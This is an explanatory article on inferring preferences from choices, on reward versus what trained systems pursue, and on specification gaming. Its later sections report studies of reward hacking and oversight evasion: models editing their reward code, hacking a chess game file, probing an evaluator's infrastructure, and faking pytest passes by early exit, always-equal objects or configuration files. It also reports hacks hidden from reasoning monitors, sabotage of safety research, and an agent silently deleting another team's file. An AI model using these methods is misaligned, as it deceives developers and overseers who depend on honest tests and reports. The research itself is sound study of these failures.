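An instruction can in principle express anything, including how much more a medical error matters than a clumsy sentence, but people may not be able to write such instructions. A *revealed preference* is a ranking inferred from what someone chooses rather than from what they say. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that stated and revealed preferences diverge systematically in people, and suggests that they may do so in AI models too.

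In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better by describing them or by giving examples of their choices. The 267 American adults in their analysis first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Then they made 13 similar new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a person's first 13 choices, another saw only the prompt, and each predicted the new choices. Participants could win money from the lotteries that the agents picked for them, so they had a reason to write useful prompts.

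| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, the prompt worked better for 28%, and there was no difference for 27%. On average, two past choices from the harder questions were as informative as a prompt.

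People's prompts fell short mostly because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, while the prompts Claude wrote averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices, so language itself was not the obstacle. The gap between people's prompts and their choices was largest for those whose choices often violated expected utility in the way that Allais's lotteries bring out, and it was not significant for those who showed no such pattern. A person who maximises expected utility needs to describe only a utility function, but someone who doesn't may also have to explain how they treat probabilities, which is harder to put into words.

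The three-point advantage is small, and the design favours past choices in two ways. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and success was judged by what people chose, not what they would endorse on reflection. Someone who wrote "always take the higher average" and then failed to do so would count as having written a bad prompt. Past choices might be much less useful for a task unlike anything the person has done before.

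Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. An agent given both kinds of information has to choose which to follow. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

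Chatbot answers differ in many more ways than lotteries, which have only prizes and probabilities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality. Features nobody had asked them about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to their ratings as those measures were.

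People's concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave to length in their ratings, while their stated priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Even so, knowing about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general prefer. People did differ in stable ways, but Chen and colleagues could not estimate those differences well from a typical history of only six conversations each.

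## Does a trained system rank outcomes as its training objective does?

Even if a designer finds a reward that ranks every policy correctly, a system trained on it may steer towards outcomes the reward doesn't favour in situations that didn't come up during training. Training uses the reward to choose a policy that earns a high return in the training situations, and that policy need not represent the reward itself.

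### Reward as a way of selecting policies

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people often confuse the score that shapes a system with the thing the system pursues. In policy-gradient training, each action changes the policy by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the policy, $G$ is the return that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $b$ is the average return and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Actions with above-average returns become more likely. The return only scales this adjustment, so the robot need not represent or predict it. After training, the firm can usually delete the reward function without changing anything the robot does.

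Turner argues that training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded actions. If the delivery robot earned its reward by heading for the address on the label, it becomes more likely to head for addresses. It could also earn reward by tampering with the sensor that registers deliveries, but training reinforces tampering only if the robot does it. If the chance of tampering is one in a million at each step, a run of 100,000 steps has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A run of a billion steps would include about 1,000 cases, even without reinforcement.

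One reply accepts most of this but separates two senses of "goal". A *target state* is a state that an agent's actions aim at, such as a parcel on the right doorstep. A *success metric* is the quantity that determines which target states the agent learns to pursue. Reward can be a success metric without being a target state. This distinction is clearest when learning stops before the system goes into use. It is less clear for a robot that keeps learning, because the robot needs some estimate of future reward to decide whether to deliver by the road it knows or try a new one that might be better.

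A trained system may also seek reward itself under some conditions. It may plan by predicting the reward of each action and taking the best, in which case deleting the reward predictor would change its behaviour. Training on many tasks with different scoring rules may favour a policy of working out what the scorer will reward, since no single target state does well on all of them. A system that understands its training might also seek a high reward to keep training from altering its other aims. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model trained on a series of tasks it could game later edited the code that computed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that trained systems seek reward, but it doesn't show that they never will.

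### Goal misgeneralisation

A correct reward can still produce a system that pursues something else if the policy doesn't contain the reward. Suppose the customer's door is always the only blue one on the street in the town where the firm trains its robot. A robot that goes to the address and a robot that goes to the blue door both earn 1 per parcel there. In another town, the customer has the street's only blue door 30% of the time, so the robot that goes to the blue door earns an average of 0.3 per parcel.

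The reward function is right in both towns, because it gives no reward for a parcel left at the wrong door. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with reward during training. Including other door colours in 1% of the training deliveries would make the two robots' average rewards differ, but only by 0.01 per parcel.

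Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent would have made the same run whether it valued the end of the level, wanted the coin and expected to find it there, or had no target and only a habit of moving right. The run alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

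### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ and define, for each history $h$,

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ takes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any policy $\pi$ gets the highest possible value under a utility function that rewards whatever $\pi$ does. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that rewards twitching. So we can't predict anything from the claim that a system maximises utility unless we limit what the utility function may depend on.

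Requiring a system's choices to fit a ranking of a fixed list of outcomes restricts what those choices can be. If a system chose between each pair of $n$ outcomes by tossing a coin, its choices would fit a strict ranking with probability $n!/2^{n(n-1)/2}$. That is 75% for three outcomes but only about one in ten million for ten. Someone who finds such a ranking can use it to predict comparisons the system hasn't made yet.

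Errors in planning raise a harder problem. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into a policy, well or badly. Very different pairs produce the same policy $\pi$:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise |
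| Always picks the worst action | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise |
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is | Any reward at all |

Since these pairs agree in every situation, observation cannot tell them apart. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because any pair that produces $\pi$ must contain enough information to describe $\pi$, and the pairs in the table contain hardly any more than that. An account of a person with real aims and particular biases would probably be longer.

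The Boltzmann model of human error has the same ambiguity. A person with rewards (3, 2, 0) and $\beta = 1$ chooses each action exactly as often as a person with rewards (−3, −2, 0) and $\beta = -1$, who tends to choose what is worse for them. An observer can infer the reward only by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, and a helper who gets the sign wrong would work against the person.

Researchers therefore need assumptions or evidence beyond the choices themselves. They can measure beliefs separately, or change a belief and see whether the choices change. If a robot that always takes the slow road switches to the fast one after getting a new map, it was probably mistaken about the roads. A contrived planner could also fit that switch, but only if the response to the map were built into it.

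### How coherent are the preferences of language models?

Mazeika and colleagues rely on restricting the outcomes to a fixed list. The largest models' preferences formed cycles in under 1% of triples, compared with the 25% that coin-tossing would produce. They also tested whether a model's utility for a lottery matches the average utility of the lottery's possible outcomes. The match improved with scale, even when the model had to infer the probabilities itself, such as those for an election result. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

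Coherence like this does not by itself show that the ranking is a goal. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models rank entities that could receive donations. The rankings that the models wrote out directly correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings computed from their pairwise choices, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding. But the models could also put the same entities in alphabetical order almost perfectly, which does not show that they prefer entities whose names come earlier in the alphabet.

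The main criticism concerns the question put to the model. Mazeika and colleagues ask which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and accept only "A" or "B", which they say mostly measures stated preferences. From the answers they derive exchange rates, such as roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life for GPT-4o. One critic suggested that models may treat the options as two pieces of news, since an option that mentions 500 people saved doesn't specify what happens to the others. When the critic reworded the options to specify who would live and who would die in each case, the differences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Defenders of the method reply that the results were stable under several other phrasings.

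The size of the exchange rates also depends heavily on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$ with the curve $a_X \ln N + b_X$. If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by $d$, the exchange rate is $e^{d/a}$. A rate of ten to one requires $d = 2.3$ if the model responds strongly to numbers, with $a = 1$, but only $d = 0.23$ if it barely distinguishes 100 lives from 1,000, with $a = 0.1$. So a large ratio may reflect indifference to quantity more than a strong preference between countries. The order of the countries is better evidence of the model's preferences than the ratio, though any ranking of lives by nationality would still be a concern.

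### Fitting costs to medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) infer a model's preferences from its decisions under uncertainty and measure its beliefs separately. In their tasks, the model reads a patient's details and diagnoses illness, rules it out or defers the decision. In another conversation, it gives the probability that the patient is ill.

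The probabilities are necessary because the same decision fits different preferences under different beliefs. Suppose a model diagnoses illness rather than ruling it out. If it puts the probability of illness at 10%, it must treat a missed illness as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, but at 50% it need only treat a missed illness as at least as bad.

If the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, and the probability of illness is $p$, then diagnosing illness has an expected penalty of $1-p$, ruling it out $4p$, and deferring 0.5. The best policy is to rule out illness when $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnose it when $p$ is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues infer the penalties from the decisions, using a formula like the Boltzmann model's to allow for random error. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful.

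The researchers studied four conditions: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and infant crying. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and a set of costs. For the last column, the decision prompt also included the model's earlier stated probability, and the researchers refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
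|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own trade-offs badly, typically overstating how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. The comparison somewhat favours the trade-offs inferred from decisions, because they were tested on the same decisions they were fitted to. In some tasks the models also deferred almost every time when the prompt gave no probability, and a constant answer is easy to fit. Even so, a user who relied on a model's description of its priorities would often predict the wrong decision.

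Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. DeepSeek R1's implied costs moved the wrong way most often, while those of GPT-5 with high thinking were the most likely to land close to the target.

The most informative test checks whether beliefs and preferences behave as separate parts. If they do, giving a model the true probability of illness should correct its beliefs without changing its costs. Predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement in decisions. Fitting new costs to the decisions made with the true probabilities raised the correlation to 0.75. Seeing an explicit probability made the models defer less, as if their cost of deferring had risen. A cost function fitted under one prompt may therefore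 not describe the model under another prompt that contains the same medical facts.

### Stated principles and choices in context

Similar shifts appear when a model first endorses a principle and then faces a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten phrasings to estimate how often a model endorses the principle. They then posed concrete cases, such as a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one person, or into two in another version. The average gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it chose accordingly was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

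Some of this gap comes from the questions. One general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the concrete version, the model must fill a blank with "she" or "he" after a sentence about a nurse, so it can't answer neutrally. Another general question is whether people in general put looks before money when they choose partners. In its concrete version, the model chooses a partner while playing a character. A model could honestly answer these two differently without contradicting itself.

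In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer options affect the match between a model's stated values and its choices. For each of 24 models, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once by asking the model which of two values matters more and once from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers from the ranking.

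When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated and revealed rankings fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they seldom picked a side. Much of the difference between the two rankings may therefore come from forcing a complete ranking on a system that doesn't have one. An answer of "depends" most naturally suggests that the model doesn't rank the options, though it could also mean that the question leaves out something relevant. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and for Claude models it made them match less well.

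A change of context can also change the outcome that a model is choosing. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one. On average, they were more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practicality. People tend to shift in the same direction. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, but a treat is arguably a different outcome from a routine purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised premium choices by 36%. It is harder to see why the payment method should matter to a buyer with a stable ranking of the products.

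Experiments with economic games give mixed results about which preferences models have. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally, and estimated that they were more averse to inequality than human participants. Hiding the social setting moved the models' choices towards maximising their own payoff. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead found almost no concern about inequality, in either direct questions or strategic games. It also found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering questions than when playing, so an estimate from questions alone would have overstated their generosity in play.

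### Do preferences affect effort?

A model's ranking of outcomes would matter most if the model worked harder for the ones at the top. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, models did not work harder for the prizes they ranked highly. Those prizes produced no reliable change in any measured feature of the text, such as length or vocabulary. The models could improve when prompted, even by a small change in wording. When the prompt ended with a role described as "world-class" instead of "skilled", judges preferred the result 61.2% of the time.

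Slama and colleagues looked at several kinds of behaviour in their five models:

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for low-ranked entities in all five |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with a donation for correct answers | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, slightly lower in one, no clear relation in two |
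| Success at web research and hacking tasks | No significant relation in any model |

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks because asking which of two entities deserves a donation is close to asking which one the model prefers. In one of the models with a positive result on reading, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The last test covered ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

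*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's effort depends on whom it is helping. The researchers told models to send money to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all persisted longer for some recipients than for others. Claude and Gemini persisted longest when they could choose the recipient themselves, even compared with being assigned the same recipients. The experiment, which the researchers call exploratory, had 50 runs per recipient and excluded runs in which the model refused.

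Their main experiments concern answers, not effort. In one, models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, picked "at random" between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. At the highest reasoning settings tested, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the models had a tool that tossed a coin, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero for all three. The models might have been favouring whatever they thought was best for the user, and that explanation fits Claude Opus 4.8's picks better than its own ratings do. For the other two models, their own ratings generally fit better.

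These findings are compatible if preferences mainly affect behaviour where the task leaves the model some discretion. Training has taught models to meet the standard set by a request for an essay or a correct answer, whoever benefits, but a request for advice, a random pick or a decision about when to give up sets no such standard. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on performance. They also consider the less worrying possibility that the preferences are associations absorbed from training data, consistent enough to produce a ranking but too shallow to motivate work. The experiments don't decide between these explanations, partly because they used different models. A better test would run the failed money transfer and the writing competition on the same models, with outcomes taken from the same fitted ranking.

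## Which mismatches lie behind observed specification gaming?

When a system scores well but defeats the purpose of its task, the fault may lie in the function, the environment, the measurement of the score or the system itself. The right repair depends on which of these failed. A better function won't help if the delivery robot can edit the log that records its deliveries.

| What failed | Example | How to recognise it |
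|---|---|---|
| The function omits or misweights something | The robot leaves parcels in the rain because only arrivals count | The bad result scores best even when every measurement is right and the robot keeps to the routes its designer expected |
| The environment allows an unforeseen route | The robot cuts through a railway tunnel that its designer thought was locked | Locking the tunnel ends the problem without any change to the function |
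| The measurement is wrong | The robot presses the doorstep sensor and keeps the parcel | An independent check gives a different score |
| The system pursues something else | The robot goes to the blue door instead of the address | The robot passes up a higher score that it was able to get |

### Omitted and misweighted terms

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published an early taxonomy of faulty rewards in 2022. A *misweighted* proxy contains the right terms in the wrong proportions. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept. In a *scope* error, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. They tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and pandemic policy. In five of the nine, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

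In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and 4 are waiting to join. If the 4 cars join, all 24 drive at 80 km/h. If they can't, 20 drive at 100 km/h and 4 stand still, so the average is 83 km/h. The proxy therefore ranks blocking the slip road above letting the cars in, even though four drivers never arrive.

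A reward can also leave out the task altogether. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and words. They prompted the model to finish with a line stating its answer. They then tested it on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
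| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The intended ranking puts a short correct answer above a long essay with no answer, but the reward reverses them. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy under such a reward. But the proof shows only that essays with and without an answer tie when they have the same length and style, unless essays with an answer tend to be shorter. In this experiment, a limit on response length broke the tie. The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, so responses grew until there was no room for the answer line.

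The model may therefore have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have run out of space. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two. If the model starts giving answers again, the omission caused harm only in combination with the limit, which is a feature of the environment.

How bad the result is depends on what the designer wanted. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a "true reward" of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right on 50% of questions and wrong on 40%, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, the average was about 0.035. A designer who fears a wrong answer as much as they value a right one lost little, since the original model was barely better than chance, but one who needed an answer lost most of the model's usefulness.

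### Unforeseen routes

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the researchers who saw it. It separates systems that exploit a flawed reward from systems that break constraints their designers meant the environment to impose. Its example of a flawed reward is a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter. The owner would rather see a mug on the table than lose it in the wrong cupboard, but the robot scores higher for hiding it there.

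In a loosely constrained environment, the function may correctly rank every outcome the designer had in mind and go wrong only on outcomes the designer thought impossible. One could still call this an omission, since penalising the forbidden route would have prevented the problem. The distinction matters because the designer was relying on a barrier, and repairing it may be easier than listing everything it was supposed to prevent.

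*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Read literally, Palisade's instruction ranks any win above any loss, but a person who asks for a win at chess normally prefers an honest loss to a forged win.

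This case could be a failure of the environment or of the measurement. If Stockfish keeps playing from the altered board, the file is the game itself, and o3 reached a winning position by a method that should have been blocked. If a separate copy of the game still shows o3 losing, o3 only falsified the record. Comparing the file with the position the engine is using would show which happened.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an unforeseen route in tests where a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking a simulated system within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one such test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI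 would rank an honest failure above an attack on its own systems, but a score that depends only on finding the sequence ranks a successful attack higher. Better isolation would have closed the route, but it would not explain why the model went outside the limits of the task.

### Scores that don't match the facts

Dharna and colleagues' collection includes a game-playing program that used drug-induced hallucinations to appear successful. Klissarov and colleagues described such a case in 2023, in the dungeon game NetHack. The program had to reach a character called the Oracle, and the scoring code judged this by what appeared next to the player on the screen. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random other creatures, so the program learned to hallucinate and wait beside a monster until it looked like the Oracle. "Reach the Oracle" was a reasonable objective, but the check gave the program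 the same credit for standing next to a hallucinated Oracle as for reaching the real one.

Programs that write code can falsify their test results in a similar way. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models on hard programming problems. The models earned reward if their code passed tests in pytest, a common testing program. Pytest runs the submitted code and loads the files that come with it, so a submission can interfere with its own test in three known ways:

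- It can end the program with a success code before pytest records a failure.
- It can return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.
- It can include a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

A designer would rank a correct program first, an honest failure second and a faked pass last. The reward scores a faked pass the same as a correct program, and both above an honest failure. To tell faked passes from correct programs, Hu and colleagues ran each submission through a stricter evaluator, which called the function directly and compared its output with the right answer. They counted a submission as a hack only if its code contained one of the three mechanisms, passed pytest and failed the stricter check. They combined these conditions because a correct program might contain suspicious code that has no effect, and a program might fail the stricter check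 for an unrelated reason.

When the system prompt described the three mechanisms, the pytest pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the mechanisms in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacks but didn't prevent them. All four models also developed hacks when they had learned about the testing environment only from documents in earlier training.

A penalty can measure the wrong thing too. The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

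If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer ranks an honest solution first, and an openly discussed hack above a silent one because monitors can catch it. The penalty reversed the order of the two hacks because it depended on what the model wrote. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause, though it is only one comparison.

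### When the system pursues something else

The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin clearly pursued something other than its reward. Tests of already trained language models are harder to interpret because the score isn't used to train the model. Any cheating therefore reflects either how the model understood the instructions or what earlier training taught it to pursue.

Adding the missing rule to the instructions helps separate these explanations. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the web for published solutions. A person might do the same if nobody had forbidden it. A prompt that listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure cut the rate to 8.5%.

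Much of the cheating therefore depended on what the instructions left out. But eight models still got passes by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. An incomplete instruction is a much weaker explanation for those runs.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, varied whether cheating appeared to benefit the agents. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models and let them see their teammates' submissions. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

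Some experiments changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". An agent that wanted only to have its work accepted should avoid a method that has just failed, though it might expect its own submission to face a more lenient check. To help find out whether that expectation explains the copying, an experiment could give agents a problem they can solve honestly and tell them that the same reviewer will reject every such cheat. Agents that still cheated would be imitating their teammates or following a habit, even though it lowered their score.

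### Effects on other behaviour

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. They taught a model ways to fool tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. As in Hu and colleagues' experiment, faked passes earned the same reward as correct programs, and the model learned to fake them. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to have good intentions. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

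The coding reward ranked solutions to coding problems and gave no credit for undermining safety research, so it does not directly explain the sabotage. Training had changed what the model did in situations the reward didn't cover. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour, which suggests that the context in which a model learns to cheat affects what else it learns. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Anthropic study, in August 2026, found that cheating in training led to more serious misalignment.

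Models that never trained on the faulty reward can pick up cheating from models that did. Hu and colleagues gave such models examples of passing code that the trained models had written for other problems, then asked them to solve new ones. The table shows how often the new submissions contained a confirmed hack.

| Model that saw the examples | 3 examples, mainly configuration files | 10 examples, mainly configuration files | 10 examples, mainly early exit |
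|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration files spread more easily because they look like reusable testing tools, while a bare exit command looks unrelated to the problem. Most of the weaker models rarely adopted either method, perhaps because they could not recognise or implement it. But GPT-5.5, a strong model, hardly ever copied either, so capability is not the whole explanation. Having the coding model or a separate model review the code reduced the number of hacks delivered, although separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

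In Vaid's experiments, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. With no teammates' work to copy, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

### How often do models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios came from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

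| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

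Faisal lists three kinds of behaviour that counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. These correspond roughly to failures of measurement, function and environment, so two models with the same rate of cheating may need different fixes. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The intended ranking puts a full store above the loss of a colleague's file, while a score for space freed reverses that order. But if the agent didn't know the file was in use, the fault was in its beliefs. Running the scenario again with a clear notice on the file would distinguish these two explanations.

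Reported rates of cheating also depend on how hard researchers look. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the ordinary prompt. The average model passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An earlier audit of the benchmark Cybench had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. The two audits covered different models and runs, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure how much the earlier one missed.

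Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model was highly effective at spotting cheating on programming problems in unambiguous cases. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

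Asking the model is a poor substitute. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Every model it tested attempted to cheat in some runs, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI treats its rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

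None of these rates measures how often models cheat in everyday use. Most of the tests contain a shortcut, by design or by accident, and a model can cheat only where it finds one. A model that takes 4% of available shortcuts would cheat on 0.04% of tasks if one task in a hundred had a shortcut, and on 2% if half of them did. The benchmarks estimate how often a model takes an available shortcut, but not how common shortcuts are in real work. Published cases are even less informative about frequency, since researchers collect them because they are striking.

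Reports from users come from real work, but nobody knows how many tasks went by without a report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and a language model labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. The site describes them as reports, not verified events. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, not of tasks, and reward hacking may be underreported because users have little reason to complain when a model fakes a passing test.
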